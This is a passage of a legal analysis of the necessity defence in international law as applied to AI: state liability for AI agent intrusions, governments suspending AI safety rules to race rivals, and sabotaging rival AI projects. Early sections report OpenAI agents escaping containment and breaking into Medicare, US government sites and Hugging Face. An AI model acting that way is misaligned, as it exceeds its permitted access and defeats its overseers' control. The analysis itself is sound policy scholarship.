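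The next question is whether the United States breached a duty of its own by failing to supervise OpenAI. The intrusion came from a company under its jurisdiction and affected another country, so a due diligence claim is conceivable. But the damage was slight and not obviously physical, and nobody's life was in danger. Australia would also have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the risk in June, when even OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. The claim would probably fail, and the United States would then have no need of necessity or any other defence. (Whether such an intrusion could violate Australian sovereignty if a state carried it out is a separate question.)

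Australian law seems to have had a gap as well. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This makes it harder for Australia to argue that any diligent government would already have had rules in place, though it does not settle the international question.

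The same claim could be much stronger next time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reported that agents had entered at least four Australian government sites by September, including Medicare, and that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The American government can no longer say that such behaviour is unforeseeable. If another agent from an American laboratory disabled a hospital network abroad and patients died, the victim state could point to physical harm and a publicly known risk.

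It could also point to existing precautions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. According to Infobae, he said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. The Medicare warning had taken almost three months.

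In November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and said that it would make AI companies report such incidents. The recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asked the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". One country's rules do not bind another, but if several countries adopt similar rules, a court could use them as evidence of what a reasonably careful government does. A state that refused to require monitoring or prompt reporting because it feared losing the AI race would then have to explain why its companies could not have monitored their systems and reported incidents promptly while still competing.

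## The conditions applied to a government that races without adequate safeguards

Suppose a state requires its AI laboratories to assess the dangers of new systems and keep those systems contained. An escaped system could do serious damage abroad, so the state owes these precautions to other countries as well as its own people. The government then suspends the rules so that its laboratories can reach superintelligence before a rival's do. Assume that the suspension breaches the state's duty to prevent serious harm abroad, and that the state pleads necessity.

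Little published work bears on this. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, considered the related question of whether the United States could lawfully interfere with China's AI research in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They concluded that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. In most cases it isn't an unlawful intervention either, so there is no earlier breach to justify a countermeasure. They did not discuss Article 25 there, but if they are right, necessity is the main defence left to a government that fears a rival's progress. How judges would treat such a plea can only be inferred.

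### Two arguments for racing

The independence argument is that a rival with superintelligence could dictate to every other country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to stay ahead of China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made a milder version of the argument in November 2026, when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

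Some people accept the premise but don't want a race. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They would rather deter such projects than compete with them. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from a similar fear and recommends that states cooperate in verifiable steps.

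A careful state could argue that it has to build powerful AI first because a less careful rival would build an AI that nobody could control. Aschenbrenner also made this argument, since he thought that a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe. The AI company Anthropic has given a similar reason for building powerful systems. But if every developer believes it has a moral responsibility to be first, they will all speed up and may all cut corners, according to an article published by CIRSD, an international relations think tank.

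A government that has just suspended its safeguards cannot easily use the careful-state argument, because it is no longer the careful state. Its best argument is that it will take risks briefly, win the race, and then use its lead to restore the precautions.

### Independence and superiority

The independence argument should satisfy the requirement of an essential interest if the government words it carefully. States have pleaded necessity to protect their existence, and freedom from foreign rule is about as important.

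A government would have a weaker case if it named superiority itself as the interest. Corn and Jensen quote a US commission that called America's technological predominance "the backbone of its economic and military power". That may be true, but only one country can be predominant at a time, whereas every country can be independent. If predominance were an essential interest, China would have the same interest in overtaking the United States as the United States has in staying ahead, and neither could protect its interest without impairing the other's.

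Bessent's version is more promising because he said what the lead is for. He had in mind Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and protecting hospitals and power grids from such attacks could well be an essential interest. But a court would ask whether better network defences would protect them just as well.

The careful-state argument meets Article 25's requirement about the interest at stake. The article lets a state protect an interest of the international community, and human survival is surely one.

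### What forecasts can prove

Conquest and extinction are grave dangers, but proving that the danger exists is hard. Under the independence argument, a government would have to show that its rival will build superintelligence, that it will do so first, that its lead will overcome other countries' defences, and that it will use the lead to subjugate them. As an illustration, if each step had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be only 24 per cent.

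Forecasts mostly concern the first step, and they differ by decades. CIRSD's article predicts many forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work humans can, before 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the Institute's stricter definition, which requires AGI to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest its experts are underestimating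 progress.

This disagreement would not by itself defeat the plea, because the International Law Commission accepted that informed experts may differ about a peril. But a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not evidence of who will have it first or how they will use it, so even a correct prediction that superintelligence will exist in 2029 would leave most of the independence argument unproven.

A peril that is not close in time must also be certain and inevitable. According to Cilluffo, in *Closing the Frontier AI Gap*, Anthropic warned in 2026 that AI might come to build itself "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but said in the same warning that this "is not inevitable". Opposing counsel would surely quote the second phrase to argue that the peril fails this test.

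They would also quote the government. On 19 November 2026 President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, his term for AI in general (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in building its own advanced chips. Politicians often exaggerate, and Cilluffo describes worry in Washington that China is closing the gap faster than many expected. But a court would want to know which of these assessments the government believed when it suspended its safeguards.

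Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a commission of the US Congress that China appears to be competing in a different race from American companies. He said the companies want AGI that can improve itself and produce runaway advantages, while China aims to spread free models that are good enough for many purposes. If he is right, a Chinese bid for decisive superiority is less likely than the independence argument assumes. China could change its aim, and a government with good intelligence of such a change would have a better case than one that relied on China's ambitions in general.

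Military experts also disagree about the third step, in which the lead overcomes other countries' defences. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers with differing views on whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance. A nuclear-armed state that could still retaliate after an attack would not obviously lose its independence to a rival with better AI. A small state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be more vulnerable, and its fear of losing its independence would be more credible.

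A government pleading necessity must show that the danger is real, while writers on deterrence need only show that governments will fear it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains these writers' theory as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence. The forecast can come true even if the fear is mistaken, because frightened governments act on what they believe.

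The careful-state argument has fewer steps, because an AI that escapes control could harm everyone whatever its makers intended. But the evidence for this danger applies to both sides. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide" because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. If they are right, the rival's project is a grave peril, but so is the government's own, and building a superintelligence first protects nobody. If they are wrong and competent engineers can control such systems, the government must show that its rival's engineers are much less competent or less careful than its own. General warnings about AI cannot show this, but reports of containment failures in the rival's laboratories might, as long as the government's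 own laboratories did not have a similar record.

### Money, talks and deterrence

A court would ask whether the government had to drop its safeguards, not whether it had to race. The government would therefore have to show that its laboratories would lose the race with the safeguards in place and win it without them.

That claim is narrow and probably hard to prove. The government could try to make up for any delay with more computing power, and could perhaps slow the rival by lawful means. In November 2026 the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Only lawful alternatives count, and such controls can be challenged under trade law, but a government that defends its controls as lawful can hardly deny that they were an available alternative.

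The Commission also counted cooperation with other states as an alternative. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By November the agenda included sharing good practice for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Meeting in Shenzhen that month, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

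This shows that the two governments can discuss AI and agree on parts of the subject, though none of it limits how fast either country builds AI or specifies what precautions it must take. A government that suspended its safeguards during such talks would have to explain why it had not at least proposed that both sides keep them.

The government would reply, with good reason, that talks may fail or produce promises that nobody can verify. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they concluded the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If AGI arrives before 2030, nine years is too long. Software is also easier to hide than missiles, and a government that kept its promise while a rival secretly broke its own could lose everything that the independence argument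 is meant to protect.

But governments can cooperate without a full treaty. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* proposes a series of achievable milestones that become stronger over time. Two governments could begin with a step as small as exchanging test results, and each step would give them evidence about whether the next was worth trying. Anthropic has proposed a global agreement on how to slow development, with a mechanism for checking that competitors respect it. A company's proposal is not an available alternative until the rival government shows some interest in it, but it does make it harder to claim that nobody could think of an alternative.

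The government's own diplomacy would matter most. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. China's president, Xi Jinping, called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's call fell well short of a verifiable offer, and he may not have meant to accept any limit that would disadvantage China. The United States could find out by making an offer. If it refused to discuss limits and later pleaded that none were available, it would rightly lose on this point.

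Defence is another lawful alternative. A state can harden its networks, disperse its forces and maintain its nuclear deterrent. Whether that is enough depends on how powerful superintelligence turns out to be, which nobody knows. The government would argue that no defence works against a vastly more intelligent opponent, but it would need more than the definition of superintelligence to prove this.

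The deterrence that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is different because it depends on a threat to sabotage the rival's project. Whether such sabotage would be unlawful is a separate question, but if it would be, the option of threatening it does not count against the plea. A government could therefore argue that its only effective alternative to dropping its safeguards was illegal.

### The risk to everyone else

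Article 25 also protects the states to which the government owes a duty to take precautions. An accident with an uncontained AI system could harm countries that never joined the race and had no say in it.

Nobody can put a reliable figure on this risk. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of human extinction do not claim it is likely. The incidents of 2026 are more concrete, though far less serious. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that, besides the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI's agents broke into several US government websites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. These agents did little damage, and they were not superintelligent. But they escaped their developers' control while the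 developers were still trying to contain them, so suspending containment rules for much more capable systems looks reckless.

The better view is probably that a serious risk can be an impairment under Article 25 even if nobody has been hurt yet, though no court seems to have decided the point. A man who fires a gun at random across a crowded square impairs the safety of the people there even if he misses everyone. If a risk could not count, any state could impose any danger on its neighbours and plead necessity until an accident happened. The racing government is also badly placed to argue that a risk is not an impairment, because its own complaint against its rival concerns a risk.

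The independence argument creates a further problem. If superintelligence allows its owner to end other countries' independence, then the government is trying to acquire that power over everyone else, including the rival. It will say that it can be trusted, but a court would not have to take its word for that. (One could answer that the act which needs excusing is the suspension of safeguards, not the victory that might follow. But the government suspended them in order to win, so it can hardly ask a court to ignore what winning would mean.)

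Other countries' interests in the outcome also vary. An ally might welcome the race and even consent to the added risk, and consent is a separate defence against the state that gives it. A country that expects to depend on foreign AI whoever wins has less reason to do either. Uribe Terán (2025), in *The AI Race*, writes that developing countries risk marginalisation because they lack infrastructure, money and technical capacity. Many of them might care more about whether superintelligence stays under control than about which great power gets it.

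The careful-state argument is stronger here, at least in theory. If the rival would lose control of its system and the government could keep control of its own, racing would make other countries safer on balance, so it would serve an interest of the international community instead of impairing it. This is the best use of the Commission's idea of weighing interests in the debate about AI. But the argument depends entirely on the government's claim to be safer than its rival, and the government weakened that claim when it suspended its safeguards.

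### Who quickened the race

A state that has contributed substantially to an emergency cannot plead necessity, and both AI powers have a good deal to explain.

US policy has encouraged rapid AI development. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that restricting AI's development "would mean paralysing one of the most promising technologies" in generations (quoted in Uribe Terán). Kelly (2025), in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, argues that the government's plan, released that July, increases the risk that AGI will emerge before its developers are ready to contain it. Lohn says that American companies are racing for the most capable systems regardless of cost. The companies' conduct is not automatically attributable to the government, but the government's decision to leave them alone could count as a contribution to the situation of necessity.

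China announced that it intends to be the leading AI power by 2030. Lohn also accuses it of theft that strengthens its industry. Its leaders have since spoken more warmly about cooperation than Trump has, and Xi said in July 2026 that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". These statements would help China's case only if its conduct matched them.

Each government would say it was responding to the other. The United States would point to China's 2030 goal, and China would point to American chip controls, which may have given it a stronger reason to develop its own chips. Both could be right, in which case neither could plead necessity. As in the Argentine cases, a new administration would probably not help its case by blaming its predecessor.

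Whether the government helped cause the emergency depends on which of the two arguments for racing it uses. Under the independence argument, the emergency is the rival's approaching dominance. The government could plausibly say that its rival wanted superintelligence anyway and would have pursued it at the same speed. Under the careful-state argument, the emergency is the rival's carelessness, which is harder to separate from the government's own behaviour. If the rival skipped its tests to keep up, the government that set the pace helped to make it careless.

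A middle power that had proposed limits for years and had no leading laboratories might have the best case on contribution, because it could honestly say that others had created the danger. But it would also have the least chance of winning the race, which would weaken its plea because dropping its own safeguards would hardly protect it.

### A worked example

Numbers make it easier to see how a plea of necessity differs from an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. The figures in the table are invented. "Dominance" means the rival ends the state's independence, and "catastrophe" means an AI accident kills everyone. The two outcomes are assumed to be mutually exclusive.

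| Policy | Chance of dominance | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the safeguards | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Race without safeguards | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Keep the safeguards and spend heavily on computing power and defence | 23% | 6% | 29% |

A government that thinks dominance and catastrophe equally bad will prefer to race without safeguards, since that gives the lowest total chance of either. Compared with keeping the safeguards, racing without them lowers the chance of dominance by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 3, so it is worthwhile as long as catastrophe is less than about 3.3 times as bad as dominance. Most people would say that the death of everyone is much worse than that, but some governments might not.

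A favourable expected-value calculation does not satisfy Article 25, because the government must first establish a grave and imminent peril. A 30 per cent chance of losing its independence would probably fail the Danube test, even though any sensible government would spend heavily to reduce that risk. An expected-value calculation can include dangers of any probability, but a court could reject the defence simply because it found the rival more likely than not to fail.

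The third policy has a slightly worse total than racing, 29 per cent against 28, so a government that compared only totals would reject it. But it is lawful and achieves 7 of the 10 points of protection that racing offers. A court would probably conclude that racing without safeguards was not the only way, although the tribunals in the Argentine cases never settled how much less effective a lawful alternative can be and still rule out the defence.

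There is also some doubt about whether racing would safeguard the state, because it still leaves a 20 per cent chance of dominance, two-thirds of the original danger. Article 25 does not say how effective the unlawful act must be, but a government that asks other countries to bear a risk of extinction should presumably have to show more than a modest improvement in its own prospects.

The total also doesn't show how the harm and the benefit are divided between countries. Suppose the racing state has 300 million people and the world has 8 billion. An extra 3 per cent chance that everyone dies means 240 million more expected deaths, 9 million in the racing state and 231 million abroad. The benefit, a lower chance that this one state loses its independence, goes mostly to its own citizens. In a simple sum, a large enough gain to one country can outweigh a loss to the rest, but the literal reading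 of Article 25 rules this out if the loss is a serious impairment. Even a court that weighed the interests would have to count the 231 million expected deaths abroad.

Finally, a calculation like this starts from today's probabilities and leaves out what caused them. Suppose the rival sped up because the state had done so earlier, and that this accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points in the probability of dominance. The best policy from now on would be the same, but the plea would probably fail because the state had created a third of the peril.

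Some parts of the plea could succeed if the numbers were more favourable. If the chance of dominance without racing were 90 per cent, the peril would be much easier to establish. If racing also lowered the chance of catastrophe, as the careful-state argument claims, the objection about other countries would largely disappear. But a court would have no past cases of superintelligence to check such numbers against.

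### When certainty comes too late

A defender of racing could repeat Nagy's objection that a state may become certain only when it is too late to act. Nobody can be certain that a rival will gain a decisive lead until the rival has it.

This is the best objection to applying the Danube test to AI, and it is partly right. The Commission observed that in cases of necessity the peril "will not yet have occurred", so it cannot have meant that a state must wait for defeat. A court should accept strong evidence of a danger that is still developing, and some such evidence could appear before a rival's lead became decisive. For instance, the rival's system might break into well-defended military networks in a way that no human team could match, or the rival might threaten to use the system unless its neighbours made concessions. Either event would be far better evidence than a forecast, though it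 would not prove that the neighbours were about to lose their independence.

However, an accident with the racing state's own AI also becomes certain only when it is too late to prevent it. If a government may act on a mere possibility that its rival will dominate, other countries may rely on a mere possibility that the government will lose control of its AI. Relaxing the standard of proof for the peril therefore helps the government little unless the court keeps a higher standard for the impairment, and it is hard to think of a principled reason to treat the two dangers differently.

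The strict rule also restricts states less than the objection implies. A state that fails to establish a peril may still develop AI as fast as its obligations allow. It loses only the right to impose certain risks on other countries without legal responsibility. If the precautions required by those obligations slow it only slightly, the strict rule will rarely determine who wins the race. A long delay would probably mean that the dangers are considerable, which gives other countries more reason to insist on the precautions.

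A government could still correctly believe that it will lose its independence unless it drops a safeguard at once, but be unable to prove it. Article 25 would not help that government. The government would very likely drop the safeguard anyway and owe reparation afterwards, like any other state that breaks its obligations. This is harsh on a government that was right, but it would be much better off than if it had lost its independence, and the prospect of owing reparation gives less desperate governments a reason to check their evidence.

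### Facts that would strengthen the plea

The plea would be much stronger if the rival had already used its AI to coerce another country. The government would then be relying on something the rival had done, and it could show the court what the system was capable of. (If the coercion was unlawful, a countermeasure might also be available, but it would not excuse the breach of a duty owed to third countries.)

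A documented refusal by the rival would also help the government's case. The government could offer to keep its safeguards if the rival kept equivalent ones, and accept inspectors in its own laboratories before asking the rival to do the same. At present, neither the United States nor China could easily show that the other had rejected such an offer. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that November's meeting was the presidents' third that year and that chips and export controls were still in dispute. While these summits continue, it is hard to argue that diplomacy has been exhausted.

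The size of the breach matters too. A government that suspended one test for six weeks, kept its other safeguards and let independent experts watch would have a far stronger case for necessity than one that lifted all its rules with no end date. The government should also decide in advance what event would end the suspension, and winning the race would be a bad choice.

The government could also offer to compensate the countries it was endangering for any material loss, and show its secret evidence to a few trusted governments or scientists with no stake in who won the race. If they agreed that the danger was real and that there was no lawful way to avert it, a court would have to take the plea seriously.

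## Sabotage or attack against a rival's AI programme

A government that deliberately damages a rival's AI project is more likely to need a legal defence than one that drops its own safeguards, because it harms a particular country rather than exposing many countries to a risk of harm.

### When sabotage breaks a rule

Corn and Jensen (2023) argue in *“Attacking” Big Data* that the United States could use some cyber operations to sabotage China's AI development without breaking international law. Their chapter reviews necessity along with sovereignty and countermeasures, but this conclusion does not depend on necessity.

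Sabotage in peacetime is an old practice. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany destroyed two million tons of war materials at a depot in New York harbour. Corn and Jensen, in their summary for the Lieber Institute, compare cyber sabotage to espionage. They find no rule that makes either unlawful in itself, so the legality of a particular operation depends on whether it breaks some other rule.

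Some writers think poisoning data, or corrupting the material an AI system learns from, is unlikely to count as a use of force. Sabotage that causes physical damage is more likely to count. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the cyber operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, as a use of force, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so.

The rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is free to decide. Corn and Jensen say that the saboteur's intended outcome matters more than whether the data is public or private. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, that might be coercion. China therefore has a better argument than their conclusion suggests. A country's technology policy is surely its own to decide, and an operation large enough to make China's goal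 of AI leadership unattainable would take that choice away, though one that delayed a single laboratory by a few weeks probably would not.

A state might also violate its rival's sovereignty without coercing it. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, report that every other state that has directly addressed the question considers it one, but that these states disagree about how much interference violates it. Switzerland asks whether an operation infringes territorial integrity or interferes with an inherently governmental function. France asks whether it has effects on French territory. An operation that permanently disabled a data centre would probably violate sovereignty under either test, but it is doubtful whether corrupting a private company's training data would.

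Governments may come to want a stricter rule. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that states increasingly have reason to want legal protection they used to resist. They now treat training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) as national security assets. Under existing tests, stealing or poisoning data may not count as a violation, so a rule against any unauthorised access would protect those assets better. It would also restrict these governments' operations abroad.

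A state that sabotaged a rival's programme would therefore argue first that it broke no rule, and plead necessity only in case a court disagreed. But it could not make either argument while denying that it carried out the operation, and states usually keep sabotage secret.

### A plea that needs no wrongdoer

Corn and Jensen's view of AI research rules out self-defence, and usually countermeasures, as justifications for sabotaging or attacking a rival's programme. Necessity is attractive because it does not require the target to have done anything wrong.

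Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of hackers who attack one country from the territory of another. The government there did not send the hackers and cannot stop them, so it has broken no obligation. The victim therefore cannot take countermeasures against it, and lawyers disagree about whether self-defence would apply. Necessity could still excuse the victim for entering foreign networks to end the attack, because the plea depends on the danger and not on who caused it. Unlike a countermeasure, it can also apply before any harm occurs.

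*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which an international group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, accepts the plea of necessity in Rule 26. The peril need not be a cyber operation, so the rule does not exclude a danger from AI research. But the threshold is high. The interest must be of "fundamental and great importance" to the state, and the peril must threaten to destroy that interest or leave it largely dysfunctional.

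The examples in this literature also differ greatly from a research programme. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, imagines malware about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline in winter, with the pressure already rising. Norway traces the malware to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who runs it, and considers destroying the server. In that case the server is the immediate source of the danger. A laboratory training an AI system is not attacking anybody, so applying Rule 26 to it would go far beyond such cases.

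### What governments have said

Several governments have published their views on necessity in cyberspace. The table is based on the accounts in Lahmann and in Arimatsu and Schmitt.

| State | Year | Position on necessity |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2019 | Does not rule it out against a cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack but seriously and imminently endangers a vital interest |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Accepts it, for example if almost the entire internet fails or financial markets suffer severe shocks |
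| Germany | 2021 | Accepts it, and does not require physical injury if the loss of function is large enough |
| Switzerland | 2021 | Accepts it in principle |
| Japan | 2021 | Accepts it in principle |
| Norway | 2021 | Accepts it, and would in some conditions allow an operation against infrastructure in a third country |
| Sweden | 2022 | Accepts it under strict conditions, but expects it to apply "only rarely" |

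These statements are better evidence of what states believe than anything the International Court of Justice cited in the Danube case. But they come mostly from European countries and describe attacks and breakdowns, not a rival's research. Lahmann adds that they give little indication of how the conditions would work in practice, and that most actual state practice on necessity concerns economic disputes.

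Germany also proposes a sliding scale, under which the more important the interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the danger can be. A government afraid of superintelligence would welcome this, since it could name national survival as the interest. But lowering the required gravity does not make the danger any more certain.

The United Kingdom warned in 1998, while the International Law Commission was still working on the Articles, that necessity "would be open to very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations". The warning fits an AI race well, though it was not about cyberspace. Britain also has less use for the plea in cyberspace than other countries because, in its view, an operation that violates only sovereignty breaks no rule.

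### An operation against a training project

Suppose a company is training an AI system that a foreign government's scientists believe will escape its makers' control. The government breaks into the company's network and ruins months of work. It admits this, accepts that it violated the other country's sovereignty and pleads necessity.

Protecting people from an uncontrolled AI is an essential interest. The peril is harder to establish, because forecasts of superintelligence face the same problems whether a government uses them to justify sabotage or attack, or to justify racing.

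The government could try to get around those problems by arguing that it had a last window of opportunity. The Tallinn experts thought that a peril can be imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. In their example, a state has reliable intelligence that a group is going to launch a devastating cyber operation, and any delay could make the operation impossible to stop. An AI project might offer a similar last chance, because its owners could copy the system to many places once it was finished.

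The last window argument is a good answer to the objection that the harm is months away, but not to the objection that it may never happen. The experts assumed that the group had decided to attack. A company training a system has decided only to build it, so the government would still need strong evidence that the finished system would cause a catastrophe. Otherwise the argument would permit sabotage of any research that is hard to undo.

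Whether a government meets the requirement that there be no other way depends first on whether it told the other country about the danger. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, a victim cannot rely on necessity if the state where the danger arises is willing and able to end it. If a government learned that a company on its territory was about to lose control of an AI, it might well shut the project down, since its own population would be among the first in danger. Lahmann would normally expect a warning before any intrusion, unless there were strong signs that it would be useless or make matters worse. A warning is more likely to fail if the project belongs to the rival's army, and it would give the army time to protect it.

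Lahmann also suggests that states prepare a plan of escalating steps, from disconnecting their own systems to disrupting foreign ones. A court could then give a state that followed its plan the benefit of the doubt, even if a later investigation found that a milder step would have worked. This is a sensible way to limit judgment by hindsight when an emergency lasts hours. An AI race lasts for years, so a court could expect a government to do much more than follow its own plan, including negotiating seriously.

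Some lawyers think the "only way" test is too strict for long and complicated crises. Lahmann discusses Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel's argument that such crises call for a combination of measures, none of which is the only way on its own. Martins Paparinskis has suggested that states may eventually replace the test with one of "reasonable means". Lahmann replies that the criticism matters less for cyber incidents, because most have a single source and few possible responses, and he doubts that a looser rule would be wise.

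An AI race is more like a financial crisis than a burst pipeline, so the criticism is stronger here. Export controls, better defences and talks might work together even if none would be enough alone. But that combination would be a lawful alternative, so the criticism does not obviously help a government that chose sabotage. It would help only if the government could show that the lawful measures could not have worked without sabotage.

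Arimatsu and Schmitt say that if several unlawful measures would work about equally well, the state must choose the one that does least harm to others. It does not have to be certain of success, but it must act as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances. Sabotage that delayed a project by two months would be hard to defend on this standard if the government had no plan for using that time.

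Article 25 also rules out a plea of necessity if the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the rival state. Arimatsu and Schmitt read this condition literally, and would resolve doubts about whether the harm is serious against the state that pleads necessity. This is a problem for a government that justifies sabotage by saying the AI race will decide which countries remain independent. If that is true, wrecking the rival's programme seriously impairs the rival's essential interest too, and if it is false, the government has lost its reason for the sabotage.

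A government that fears a loss of control over AI can escape this dilemma, because an AI that threatens everybody also threatens the country building it. Stopping the project would then protect the rival's essential interests, although the rival would probably disagree. The government would still have to avoid harming bystanders. Russia's NotPetya operation of 2017 was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world, and an operation that accidentally disabled hospitals in a third country would be very hard to excuse.

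A government's own part in causing the danger can also weaken its plea. The Tallinn experts thought a state could plead necessity even if it had merely failed to protect its own networks. Lahmann disagrees where the failure amounts to complete negligence and helped to cause the emergency, since states have repeatedly accepted that responsible behaviour includes basic cybersecurity. His reasoning would count against a government that let its laboratories guard their models so badly that a rival stole one, and then sabotaged the project the rival built on it. A government racing to build the same kind of system would be in an even worse position, because it could end part of the danger by stopping its own project.

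Even if a plea of necessity succeeded, the government might still have to pay for the computing time and equipment the company lost. In a permanent campaign to keep a rival behind, each act would need a new emergency to justify it.

### Help from allies

A small country that fears a foreign AI project but lacks the skill to interfere with it might ask an ally to help. The law of self-defence expressly allows collective action. States disagree about whether the law of countermeasures does, with Estonia in favour and France against, and the question is even less settled for necessity.

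Lahmann would not let an ally act on the small country's behalf, because the plea should be available only to a state that is itself in an emergency. The United States could therefore not destroy the server near Moscow for Norway and rely on Norway's plea, but it might be able to give Norway the code it needed. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another only if the other state's act is wrongful. The helper has therefore done nothing wrong if necessity justifies the act, but may be responsible if necessity only excuses the state in danger, because the act then remains wrongful.

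Lahmann finds good arguments on both sides, but thinks the wording of the Articles favours allowing help. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that allowing help could escalate a dispute by drawing in technologically advanced states. They also warn that forbidding it would tempt victims to call every serious incident an armed attack to get help under self-defence.

The concern about escalation seems more serious in an AI race. The countries best able to help are often the ones building the most advanced AI, and each has its own reasons to slow a rival. A court should be suspicious of a leading AI power that sabotaged its main competitor at the request of a small ally.

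Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state must accept another country's lawful offer of help before it can rely on necessity to break an obligation. A minority thought that the state need only consider its own capabilities. On the majority's view, a government could not rely on necessity to sabotage a dangerous AI project if a third country had offered to persuade the owners to stop and had a realistic chance of succeeding.

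### Necessity and the use of force

A missile strike on a data centre is legally different from a cyber operation that spoils a training run. The UN Charter bans the use of force, with its own exceptions for self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises.

The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 25 leaves the use of force to the rules that govern it. In paragraph 21, the Commission acknowledged that governments have occasionally invoked necessity to excuse military action abroad, mainly in claims to humanitarian intervention, but said that Article 25 does not cover whether such intervention is lawful.

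Some lawyers nevertheless think necessity might excuse smaller uses of force. Necessity cannot excuse breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression, but Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that the wider ban on force is not peremptory, because peremptory norms allow no exceptions, whereas states may use force in self-defence or with consent. Other lawyers regard the whole ban as peremptory and treat the exceptions as part of its definition. In 1980 the Commission left open whether necessity might cover some incursions less serious than aggression.

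The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether necessity can justify force. Some thought that force always harms an essential interest of the target, so it can never satisfy Article 25. The others would allow it in limited circumstances, because they worried that a state might otherwise have no remedy against a devastating cyber operation that was not an armed attack or whose perpetrator was unknown. They also noted that an operation can count as force without destroying anything or injuring anyone, for instance by permanently disabling a system.

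The second group's argument has some appeal when the target is a computer that is attacking a hospital, but it would justify very little against an AI programme. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the bombardment of another state's territory, so an air strike on even a small data centre would probably fall within the peremptory ban, although the definition lets the Security Council decide that an act was not grave enough to be aggression. At most, the argument could cover a cyber operation that barely counts as force, and even then the plea would depend on a disputed reading of the law.

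Sabotage that amounts to force could also expose the saboteur to attack. The International Court of Justice treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, but the United States treats any unlawful use of force as one. If the United States disabled a Chinese data centre in a way that counted as force, its own legal doctrine would entitle China to respond with force in self-defence.

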